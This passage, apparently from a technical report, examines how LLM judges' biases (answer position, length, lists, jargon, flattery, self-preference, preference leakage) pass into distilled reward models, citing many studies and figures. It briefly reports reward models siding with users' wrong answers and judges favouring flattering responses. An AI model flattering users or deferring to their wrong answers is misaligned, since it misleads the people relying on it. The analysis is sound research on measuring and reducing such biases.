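A pairwise student receives the two responses in order, so it can learn the judge's position bias. In the example above, if each training pair keeps the judge's order, the student can fit the 95% and the 27% separately and reproduce the bonus of 2 in full. Shuffling before the judge labels the pairs doesn't prevent this. The team has to shuffle again before training, so that the student's order is unrelated to the judge's. The better response then has an average label of 0.61 in either position, so the student doesn't learn a position bias from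 the labels.

Trained pairwise judges have position bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested four language models fine-tuned to judge responses. The researchers put the better response first, then swapped the two. The swap made 15.1% of the correct verdicts wrong for Selene-1-Mini, 15.5% for Auto-J, 30.8% for Prometheus and 31.5% for JudgeLM. The paper marks position bias as not applicable for the seven single-response reward models it tested.

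These results are weak evidence that the models learned the bias from their training labels. Two Qwen models of similar size that were not specifically trained as judges lost 30.0% and 45.8% of their correct verdicts in the same test, so the bias could come from the base models. JudgeLM was also right on only 51.6% of these pairs before the swap, so many of its changes may be arbitrary. Researchers could isolate the effect of the labels by training two copies of a pairwise student on the same verdicts and reshuffling the answer order for only one of them.

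Training can also discourage position bias. The survey describes methods that reward a pairwise judge both for correct verdicts and for giving the same verdict when the order of the two responses is swapped.

### Answer order inside the question

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports "position bias" in five reward models that score each response alone. There the term refers to the position of the correct option in a list within the user's prompt, which is a different phenomenon from a judge's position bias. For example, a prompt might ask whether the capital of Australia is Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne or Perth. The reward model scores each city as a separate response, and the researchers check whether the model ranks Canberra highest less often when the prompt lists Canberra last.

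All five models showed position bias. With the options written out in a sentence, moving the correct answer between first and last place changed accuracy on school maths questions by 4.4 to 37.2 percentage points. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, favoured the last option, while the other four tended to favour the first.

The order of the options in a prompt is part of the text that the student reads, unlike the order in which a judge sees two responses. A judge that favours the first option listed would therefore pass on a bias that the student can learn. Swapping the responses would leave the list unchanged, so the team would have to shuffle the list to remove the bias.

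Fein and colleagues don't show that the models learned this bias from a judge. Two of the five are 8-billion-parameter models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training pipeline. On the maths questions, the accuracy gap was 24.3 points for the Llama-based model and 7.5 for the Qwen-based one. Since their labels came from the same pipeline, much of that difference probably comes from the base models.

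## Do length and style biases pass from the judge to the reward model?

A judge's bias toward long or heavily formatted answers can pass to the reward model through a small number of labels. In one experiment, about 500 consistent pairs among tens of thousands were enough to make a reward model favour lists. It is much less clear how often this happens in practice, because very few studies have had people and an LLM judge label the same pairs and then compared the reward models trained on each set of labels. Reward models trained without any LLM judge also favour long answers, though some recent ones have the opposite bias.

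### Four possible sources of a length bias

If a distilled reward model scores long answers too highly, the bias could come from the judge's labels, which are the most obvious possible source, or from the pool of responses, the base model or the training process.

The pool of answers matters because length and quality are often correlated. Suppose each pair contains a long answer from a strong model and a short one from a weak model, and a judge with no length bias prefers the strong model's answer 80% of the time. The longer answer then wins 80% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39 in the Bradley-Terry model. A judge biased toward length might pick the longer answer 88% of the time, for a gap of 1.99. Only the difference of about 0.6 comes from the judge's bias, and any competent labeller would produce the rest.

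A reward model can also get preferences from its base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings, then used them to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based model did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. With 77,000 training pairs, the difference shrank at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. The two models became similar only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after that many.

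These experiments tested values, and length probably behaves differently. Preference datasets contain few comparisons between one-word answers, so the labels give little evidence against the base model's initial preferences among them. Length differs in almost every pair, so the labels should override an initial preference for length much sooner.

Training can also exaggerate a small imbalance in the labels. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, none labelled by an LLM judge. WebGPT's labels came from people, Stack's from votes on a question-and-answer site, and RLCD's from the prompts used to generate the responses, such as an instruction to be unhelpful. The researchers measured how strongly each model's scores correlated with length among eight answers to the same prompt. They also trained models on balanced versions of the datasets,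 in which the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter.

| Dataset | Longer response preferred in the labels | Correlation of score with length | Correlation after balancing | Accuracy before and after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5%, 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70%, 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80%, 73.1% |

WebGPT's labels favour longer answers the least, but its reward model's scores correlate most strongly with length. If a reward model learned only that longer answers win 51% of comparisons, its scores would rise with length, and the correlation could be close to 1. A high correlation can therefore mean that the model learned little besides length, which fits the low accuracy on WebGPT. Whatever the cause, a team that picks the highest-scoring answer tends to get the longest one.

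Singhal and colleagues also tracked how confidently the model ranked each training pair over several passes. Its confidence stayed low on most pairs. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, the longer response had won, and in its most confident mistakes it had usually picked the longer response. The model apparently relied on a small set of easy pairs in which length gave the right answer.

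Balancing the labels removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but not on RLCD. RLCD replies average only 45 tokens, so perhaps the longer ones really are more helpful, and a model that learns to recognise helpfulness scores them higher.

### The same pairs with different labellers

To isolate the judge's contribution, researchers have to change only the labeller, keeping the pairs, base model and training settings fixed, and then test the resulting reward models on counterfactual pairs. Two studies come close to this by comparing human and AI labels, but both report the length of the trained chatbot's outputs instead of the reward model's own bias.

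Lee and colleagues trained one summariser with human labels and another with PaLM 2 Large's labels for the same pairs of summaries. Summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 161 after training with human labels and 164 after training with AI labels, so nearly all of the growth occurred with human labels too. Length also explained a similar amount of each summariser's success. When the researchers estimated how often people would prefer the trained summaries at equal length, the win rate over the starting model fell from 71% to 59% with AI labels and from 73% to 61% with human labels.

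The comparison has limits. The reward model for AI labels started from a version of PaLM 2 already trained to summarise, while the one for human labels started from the plain model. An off-the-shelf language model also helped choose the training checkpoint for each summariser, which could have made their summaries more similar in length. And summaries can't get much longer, so an AI judge's preference for longer text might have a larger effect in open-ended chat.

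*AlpacaFarm* (2023) covers more general instructions. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators, made by prompting three OpenAI models, labelled outputs from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The crowdworkers preferred the longer output 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. They preferred outputs with lists 69% and 63% of the time, respectively. On the Bradley-Terry log-odds scale, the simulated annotators favoured length by only 0.09 more than the crowdworkers did, and lists by 0.27 less. Training on either kind of feedback made outputs longer.

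However, the similarity is partly by design. The developers wanted their 13 simulated annotators to behave like a varied group of people, and told one to prefer long outputs and another to prefer short ones. An ordinary judge with a single prompt may differ more from people. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) found in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did.

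*Codifying the Judge* also kept the pairs and the base model fixed when it compared GPT-4's labels with those of Python programs. But we can't tell from the accuracies described earlier which of the two students has the stronger length bias.

Relabelling the same responses is a better way to measure a judge's length bias than comparing datasets. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, conclude that GPT-4 usually has stronger format preferences than people do. In their AlpacaEval data, where GPT-4 is the judge, preferred responses are 36% longer than the others on average, compared with 20% in a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena. But in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled, they are only 13% longer. The three datasets have different prompts and responses, and UltraFeedback's instructions ask for separate scores for qualities such as truthfulness, so we can't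 tell from these averages how much GPT-4 itself adds to the length difference.

### How a few hundred pairs create a preference for lists

Zhang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether biased labels produce a biased reward model. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every example with a list. They then added a small number of pairs whose responses were identical except that one had list formatting, always labelling the response with the list as better. For each mixture, they trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B for one pass over the data and tested it on 200 new pairs that differed only in list formatting. They repeated the experiment with bold text.

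| Biased pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

Adding at most about 500 pairs (0.7%) raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Adding only 100 pairs produced most of that increase.

This small number of pairs is enough because nothing else in the training data opposes them. A feature affects the gap between two scores only if it differs between the responses, so pairs without lists can't change how many points the reward model adds for a list. After the researchers removed the lists, only the added pairs affected this number, and all of them pushed it up.

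The outcome would be very different if the original data contained lists. Suppose 10,000 of the original pairs had a list on one side only, and the response with the list won half of them. Adding 500 pairs in which the list wins would raise the share of wins for lists to 5,500 out of 10,500, or 52.4%, and the best-fitting weight would be only 0.10. The weight depends on the share of wins among pairs that differ in the feature, so the size of the whole dataset is almost irrelevant. If a judge prefers the list in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, the best weight is 0.41, whether such pairs make up 1% of the data or all of it. More pairs only help the student reach that weight.

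By this reasoning, a judge's bias should be most dangerous for features that are rare in the training data, provided the judge is consistent about them. A strange preference about a feature that appears in only a few hundred pairs could determine how the reward model treats that feature everywhere.

The percentages in the table show how often the response with the list scored higher, not by how much. If two responses are identical apart from the list, even a tiny positive weight on lists makes the response with the list score higher every time. A preference of 77.5% could therefore mean a strong bias that doesn't affect some responses, or a weak one that small differences in wording often outweigh. A weak bias would rarely change the ranking of answers that differ clearly in quality.

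The experiment is also more extreme than ordinary distillation, because the added labels favoured the list every time, while a real judge often prefers the plain answer when it is better. The added pairs were new, so the experiment changed the pool as well as the labels. Adding the same pairs with random labels would have been a useful control. Still, the consistent labels almost certainly caused the student's preference for lists, because the remaining data, base model and training were the same in every run, and random labels would have given the student no reason to favour lists.

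The bold column suggests that labels aren't the only cause. Trained without any examples of bold text, the reward model still preferred it in 57.5% of the 200 test pairs. That is only slightly more than chance would explain, but if the preference is real, it must come from the base model or from a related feature that remained in the data.

### A judge's bias does not always reach the student

Zhang and colleagues' tests also suggest that a student can avoid inheriting a judge's strong biases. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of otherwise matching pairs and the version with emojis in 86.8%. Zephyr is a chatbot trained with DPO on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. Tested in the same way, its implied reward was higher for the bold version in only 37.5% of pairs and for the emoji version in 26.5%.

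UltraFeedback's detailed scoring instructions may have kept GPT-4's style preferences out of the labels. Only about 1% of the responses contain emojis, so Zephyr also had few examples to learn from. The comparison is imperfect because a DPO model is not a standard reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may behave differently from the version that wrote the labels. But a team that measures a judge's bias with one prompt shouldn't assume that student models trained on labels from a different prompt will share it.

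Simple statistics about the training labels don't reliably predict the student's preferences either. Zephyr favoured exclamation marks in 72% of the test pairs, although they were slightly less common in the preferred training responses (22.5%) than in the others (24.0%). The paper nevertheless describes Zephyr's preferences as consistent with its training data.

### Jargon, flattery and vagueness

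Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions for each of their five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness). A language model rewrote an answer to each question to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so that any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. They tested four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public preference data from Skywork, and three LLM judges.

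Across the features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed most on jargon and vagueness, which they preferred far more often than people did. They favored flattery slightly less than people did.

The researchers then measured how the presence of a feature correlated with human and reward model preferences on these pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for human votes, a slight preference against the features, and +0.36 for the reward models, a clear preference for them. The paper calls the features nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this understates the problem because the two correlations have opposite signs.

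To see whether the training data could explain this, they looked at 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response used jargon, it was labelled the better response 54.4% of the time, a much weaker bias than the 65.5% for lists mentioned earlier. This could plausibly have led the reward models to score jargon higher, since even a small bias can determine the ranking of two otherwise equal answers.

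The explanation works less well for vagueness. For length, flattery and vagueness, the correlations in the training labels were close to those in the human votes on the rewritten pairs. The negative average suggests that those voters disliked vague answers, so the training labels probably didn't favour vagueness much either. The reward models' preference for vague answers might instead come from the base models, or from another feature that vague answers share with good ones, such as covering many aspects of a question.

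The paper shows that a modest imbalance in the labels can accompany a much stronger preference in the reward model, but it doesn't show that an LLM judge caused the biases. It treats the Skywork labels as human preferences, but the collection combines several datasets, and the analysis doesn't separate labels by who or what produced them. It also doesn't compare reward models trained on the same pairs with different labels.

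The LLM judges in the study had different biases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. A reward model distilled from these judges might well favor flattering answers more than the four Skywork-trained models did. This is a prediction, since the study did not include such a model.

### How biased are current reward models?

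Fein and colleagues tested length bias with school maths questions. Each question had a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect answer of about 184 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

The oldest of Fein and colleagues' five models, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct answer little more often than chance when the answers were ordinary, but often picked it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias, sometimes ranking a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The researchers attribute this to datasets that developers had curated to remove a preference for length. The language model that added the padding might also have made some correct answers worse, but that wouldn't explain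 why the oldest model scored the padded answers higher.

Length bias in reward models seems to have become much weaker since 2023. That year, Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between score and length among answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues later used five reward models to score 64 answers to each of several hundred general prompts, the correlation averaged about 0.10 in absolute value. The two studies used different prompts and different chatbots to write the answers, so part of the drop may not be due to the reward models.

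Correlations between length and score across prompts can be misleading. On RewardBench 2, the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.27 with length, even though Fein and colleagues count it among the models that penalise padding. Good answers in that benchmark may tend to be longer, or some prompts may lead to both longer answers and higher scores.

Other style biases remain large. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The models also showed a more harmful kind of flattery. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the model sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. Two Skywork-Reward-V2 models share a training pipeline, but the one with 8 billion parameters sided with the user 24% of the time and the one with 0.6 billion did so 43%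 of the time, so the student's size probably affects how well it resists this error.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* compares reward models with LLM judges on the same test, called JudgeBiasBench. The researchers rewrote pairs so that the worse response had more of a feature and the better response had less, then counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. Some of the results were:

| Model | Length | Attractive formatting | Flattery |
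|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 12.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 22.2% | 46.8% | 13.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 35.2% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | 66.0% | 41.1% | 39.7% |

The two V2 models have similar results despite their different base models, so the training data seem to matter more than the base model for these features. The two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B support this, since V2 was less than half as sensitive to formatting as the older v0.2.

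This is evidence that AI labels don't necessarily produce a strong bias. Language models labelled most of the 26 million pairs behind the V2 series, with help from human-checked examples. The older collection had fewer than 100,000 pairs. Because the number of pairs, the filtering and the labellers all changed together, we can't tell from the comparison what the AI labels contributed, but they clearly didn't prevent a large improvement.

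JudgeBiasBench may also make reward models look more biased than they are. Across all nine biases tested, the rewriting made 288 of the Llama-based V2 model's correct verdicts wrong and 243 of its wrong verdicts correct, so its accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%. Many of the changed verdicts were probably on pairs so close that any rewording could have changed the result.

On the other hand, the test can't detect an over-correction, because it lengthens only the worse response, like the CALM padding test described earlier.

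### When people prefer long answers too

One objection to this research is that people like longer answers, so a reward model that favours them may be working as intended. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias but acknowledges that the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero. A thorough explanation with evidence is usually longer than a vague one, and users sometimes ask for more detail.

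An experiment by Singhal and colleagues gives the objection some support. They trained chatbots with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length, which was longer than the chatbot's usual answers. On WebGPT, simulated annotators preferred the results to the starting model's answers 56% of the time, nearly as often as with a learned reward model (58%). The annotators' preference for length doesn't fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight ordinary answers gave a win rate of 48% with an average of 141 tokens, while the chatbot trained for length wrote 118. Training for length seems to have also made the answers more descriptive. The researchers credit a penalty that kept the chatbot close to its original behaviour and so discouraged repetition.

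People prefer long answers mostly for what the extra words contain. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) finds that human labels also favour longer responses, but argues that length is only a superficial factor in how people judge quality. A reward model should therefore reward added explanation and not padding. It can learn the difference only if the training data include long answers that lose because they are padded.

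The length bias that matters for distillation is how much more the judge prefers longer outputs than people do on the same pairs. The simulated annotators in *AlpacaFarm* chose the longer output 64% of the time, but they had almost no length bias by this standard because people chose it about as often. They preferred lists less than people did, which counts as a bias against lists. This standard uses people's choices as the reference, though, and careless voters may reward length without reading. The maths test avoids this problem because no reasonable preference for brevity or detail justifies ranking a wrong answer above a correct one.

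Even a legitimate preference for length can lead to overlong answers once a chatbot trains on it. Suppose people like extra detail in answers of up to 300 words and find anything longer tiresome, but the training pairs contain no answers over 300 words. The reward model may learn that every additional word helps and go on rewarding length at 800 words. Perfect human labels on those pairs would have the same effect, so replacing the judge wouldn't help. The team would need to add longer answers to the training pairs.

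## Does a judge's preference for its own writing reach the reward model?

A judge's preference for its own writing can probably reach the reward model, but this hasn't been clearly demonstrated in a reward model that scores one response at a time. The closest evidence is that small generative judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts were unusually bad at rejecting poor answers written by GPT-4. Much of that effect seems to come from GPT-4's written explanations, which aren't part of an ordinary reward model's training data. Reward models also tend to favour the writing of the model they were built from, so a preference for one model's style may not come from the judge.

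### Bias or better answers?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) separates self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs, from self-recognition, the ability to tell which outputs are its own. A judge can favour its own outputs without recognising them if, for example, it gives high marks to short paragraphs with a closing summary and also happens to write that way.

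A strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. To allow for this, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge's verdicts on its own answers with those of a panel of three other language models. The panel preferred Qwen2.5-72B's answers to Llama 3.1 70B's in 54.5% of pairs, while Qwen preferred its own in 52.3%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself relative to the panel. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of pairs, would have suggested self-preference instead. The panel is an imperfect reference, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs.

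Small models are the most biased by this measure, but guessing can produce the same result. The excess was 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. A judge that guesses picks its own answer half the time, so if its answers deserve to win only 8% of comparisons, guessing alone produces an excess of 42 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of the two, and replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival. If the judge votes for the replacement just as often, its original vote had nothing to do with authorship. Some of the results on general instructions were:

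| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over the vote for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest model was guessing, and the excess grows with model size, the opposite of the trend Chen and colleagues found. Across all their experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. The control is somewhat coarse, because two answers can lose to the same rival by very different margins. A 32-billion-parameter model's losing answers may well be better than the replacements, in which case part of the 11.9 points reflects a real difference in quality.

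*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) similarly reports that, on questions with checkable answers, stronger models favour their own answers more, but mostly when those answers are better. It also finds that long reasoning before the verdict makes models less likely to favour their own answers when those are worse.

More recent judges still show some of the bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. An analysis of 7,489 verdicts found that judges were modestly more lenient towards responses from their own model family, after adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. This leniency didn't change the comparison between models much.

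Judges may favour model-written text in general, with little extra preference for their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and machine descriptions of the same products, papers and films. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones, in 77% to 95% of trials, while people chose them in 36%. The extra preference for a model's own text was only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment would almost certainly have detected an extra preference of 5 points, though it used older models and short descriptions.

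If LLM judges share a preference for model-written text, replacing one with a judge from another company won't remove it. But the preference matters less for distillation than its size suggests. Language models usually write both responses in a distillation pair, so both get the same bonus and it cancels out.

### How a student could learn it

A reward model is trained without author labels, so it can learn only that responses with certain style cues, such as those in the previous section, tend to win.

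Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of its own answers, so that they win 62% of comparisons with equally good answers from another model. A student that could always tell the two styles apart would learn the full bonus. If it identifies the judge's answer in 80% of pairs, the answers it attributes to the judge win $0.8 \times 0.62 + 0.2 \times 0.38 = 57\%$ of the time, and it learns a bonus of about 0.3. It will then give that bonus to any answer in the same style, including answers the judge didn't write.

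A reward model could learn to recognise a style that its judge can't identify. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. A small BERT classifier could then read an answer and identify which of the three models the chatbot had learned from with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The three large models did no better than guessing when asked to recognise answers from chatbots trained on their own output.

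For the preference to reach the reward model, the training data must also include pairs in which only one answer has the judge's style. Many pairs do, because teams often include the judge's own answers among those being compared. Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained their RM-Distiller students partly on answers the judge had written.

A reward model can learn to favor the judge's style from correct labels, just as it can learn to favor length. This can happen if the judge's answers are better on average and the model detects style more easily than quality. The model will then overrate the judge's bad answers, as it would if it had inherited self-preference, which makes the inherited bias harder to measure.

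A judge's preference for its own writing may also reach the reward model by a less visible route. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge can pass behavioural traits to a neutral student solely through which of two responses it marks as better. The main experiments needed access to the judge's output probabilities, and the researchers left transfer between model architectures to future work, so I wouldn't assume that this happens when GPT labels ordinary pairs for a Llama-based reward model.

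### Students of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

*Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of inheritance. It defines teacher preference bias as a student's tendency to favour its teacher's responses much more often than those responses are better.

They started with two public sets of answer pairs, AutoJ and Preference Collection, which include answers by GPT-4. GPT-4 had also labelled the pairs, with written feedback explaining each choice. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write its own feedback and labels for the same pairs, then fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B on either GPT-4's output or GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The training sets were small, with about 3,400 pairs from AutoJ and 2,000 from Preference Collection.

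The resulting students are generative judges, not single-response reward models. They read both responses together, write feedback and then name a winner.

To test for bias, the researchers used pairs of responses from the OffsetBias benchmark. In each of these pairs, GPT-4 was told to write the worse response, for instance by going off topic or including factual errors, and another model wrote the better one. A judge that guessed would be right half the time.

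| Training pairs | GPT-3.5's student | GPT-4's student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ, all | 0.269 | 0.182 | 0.087 |
| AutoJ, identical labels only | 0.230 | 0.180 | 0.050 |
| Preference Collection, all | 0.314 | 0.253 | 0.061 |
| Preference Collection, identical labels only | 0.320 | 0.247 | 0.073 |

GPT-4's students did worse than GPT-3.5's in every row, though they were better at judging ordinary answers. After training on all of Preference Collection, for example, GPT-4's student matched human choices on 73.4% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 68.1% for GPT-3.5's.

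Most of the failure on OffsetBias existed before any teacher was involved. Mistral-7B scored 0.322 without training on a teacher's data, so it already preferred GPT-4's bad answers in about two thirds of pairs. Training on GPT-4's AutoJ data lowered its score by 14 points, and training on GPT-3.5's lowered it by 5.

OffsetBias also can't fully separate a preference for GPT-4's writing from a preference for fluent answers that miss the point, because GPT-4 wrote all the bad answers in this subset. A matching set of bad answers by another model, such as Claude, would have been a useful control. The researchers also compared the students with human votes on MT-Bench pairs containing one GPT-4 answer, and again found that GPT-4's students favoured GPT-4. An advantage of this second test is that GPT-4's answers weren't deliberately bad.

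More accurate labels might also explain the difference between the students, though one result counts against this. If GPT-4's answers are usually better, a more accurate teacher will mark them as better more consistently, and its student will learn a stronger link between GPT-4's style and quality. But a student taught by Qwen2.5-7B on the AutoJ pairs scored 0.360 on OffsetBias, higher than untrained Mistral, and was slightly more accurate on MT-Bench than GPT-4's student (71.5% against 70.0%). So learning to judge well doesn't require learning to favour GPT-4, and something in GPT-4's output probably made the bias worse.

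### Did the labels carry the bias, or the explanations?

Liu and colleagues conclude that both the labels and the written feedback carried the bias. For the rows with identical labels, they kept only the pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner, so the two students differed only in the feedback they learned to write. GPT-4's student still did worse, which is good evidence that feedback carries some of the bias. The difference was smaller than with all pairs, so Liu and colleagues infer that labels carry the rest.

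The second inference is weak. The difference grew on Preference Collection, and it shrank on AutoJ only because GPT-3.5's student got worse. If GPT-4's disputed labels had made its student favour GPT-4, removing them should have raised that student's score, but the score fell from 0.182 to 0.180 on one dataset and from 0.253 to 0.247 on the other.

That fall could still mean that labels matter. Perhaps GPT-3.5 had marked GPT-4's answer as worse in the disputed pairs, and dropping those pairs removed a useful correction. But on Preference Collection, GPT-3.5's student improved slightly instead. The filter also can't remove a bias that the two teachers share, and they may share some because both come from OpenAI.

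Another of their experiments suggests that feedback matters more than labels. Dropping GPT-4's doubtful labels from AutoJ without changing its feedback raised the student's OffsetBias score only from 0.182 to between 0.204 and 0.207. Having a second model revise the feedback without changing the labels raised it to 0.335. A label-only version reached 0.274, but it apparently also included examples with GPT-3.5's feedback, so the gain can't be attributed to the labels alone.

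The feedback suggests why it would matter if a reward model inherited this preference. In the cases examined, GPT-4 praised depth, citations and informativeness, which are typical of its own answers. Its student model praised vivid, knowledgeable answers that were off topic.

A standard reward model trains only on the labels, so it should inherit less bias than the students in this study did if most of their bias came through the explanations. A small effect through the labels is still plausible, and the study doesn't rule out a larger one in bigger datasets.

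### A preference that comes from the base model

A reward model's preference for one model's writing can come from its base model instead of the judge. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had reward models rank answers from eight language models to each of 977 prompts, then compared the average ranks between reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. All the reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain why one group ranked a language model higher than another group did.

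Each group slightly preferred its own base model's answers. Tulu-based reward models, for example, ranked Tulu's answers higher than the Llama-based and Qwen-based ones did. This preference remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data, so it can't come from the labels alone.

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation either. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were trained from the same pretrained model, so any difference between reward models built on them must come from the later training that gave each its own style. This adds to the finding by Christian and colleagues that base models affect which values a reward model favours. They traced those differences to the probabilities that the base models assign to words before any reward training. One pair of reward models still differed clearly after training on more than 630,000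 preference pairs with a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

The training data had a separate effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on Skywork's data did. GPT-4o wrote the Tulu labels, but the favoured answers were Tulu's, so this isn't evidence that GPT-4o prefers its own writing. The data included answers by an early version of Tulu, and the developers used the same data to train a later version. A reward model trained on those labels should favour answers from a chatbot trained to satisfy them.

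Training reward models on the same pairs with different labellers, as described in the previous section, would show whether a preference comes from the judge. Suppose a Llama-based reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels overrates Llama's answers. If it does so just as much when trained on Claude's labels, the preference comes from the base model. If it overrates GPT-4o's answers only when GPT-4o wrote the labels, the judge is the likely source. The two sources are harder to separate when the judge and student come from the same family. Zhou and colleagues had a Qwen model label pairs for a Qwen-based student, so any preference for Qwen's style in that student could have come from the judge or the base model.

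Fein and colleagues measured sensitivity to style more directly, but their results don't establish its cause. They calculated how likely each of 4,800 answers was under one of ten language models, relative to the others, and correlated this with the scores of five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for each reward model some individual styles reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. These correlations may partly reflect quality, since one model's typical answers may be better. The method also needs token probabilities from the model whose style is being measured, so the researchers couldn't apply it to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, which include many of the most common judges.

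A judge's preference for one model family's style does less harm in reinforcement learning than in comparisons of chatbots from different families, where it directly distorts the result. In reinforcement learning, all the answers to a prompt come from the same chatbot, so any style bonus they share cancels. Only differences in how strongly the answers show the favoured style affect training, and those will gradually push the chatbot towards it.

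Reward models may even work better when they share a lineage with the chatbot they train. Malik and colleagues used different reward models to train a Tulu chatbot that initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Good reward models built on Tulu and trained on matching prompts raised its average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Those built on Llama Instruct scored higher on the reward model benchmark but raised the chatbot's average only to between 54.5 and 56.4.

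### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues use the term "preference leakage" for a judge's bias towards chatbots trained on text from the judge or a related model. The chatbot learns the style of that text, and the judge then overrates the chatbot's answers.

They fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B on 30,000 answers from one of the teachers, then had the teachers judge the resulting chatbots against each other. Their score is based on the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 10 points higher, or 20% of the average. The final score averages these percentages for the two students.

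For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the score was 23.6%, roughly what win rates of 62% and 38% would produce. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B it was −0.1%, so the effect isn't universal. The researchers studied the GPT-4o and Gemini pair further:

| How the judge relates to the chatbot's training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
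| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| An older or newer series from the same company | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled pairs, used for DPO | 5.2% |

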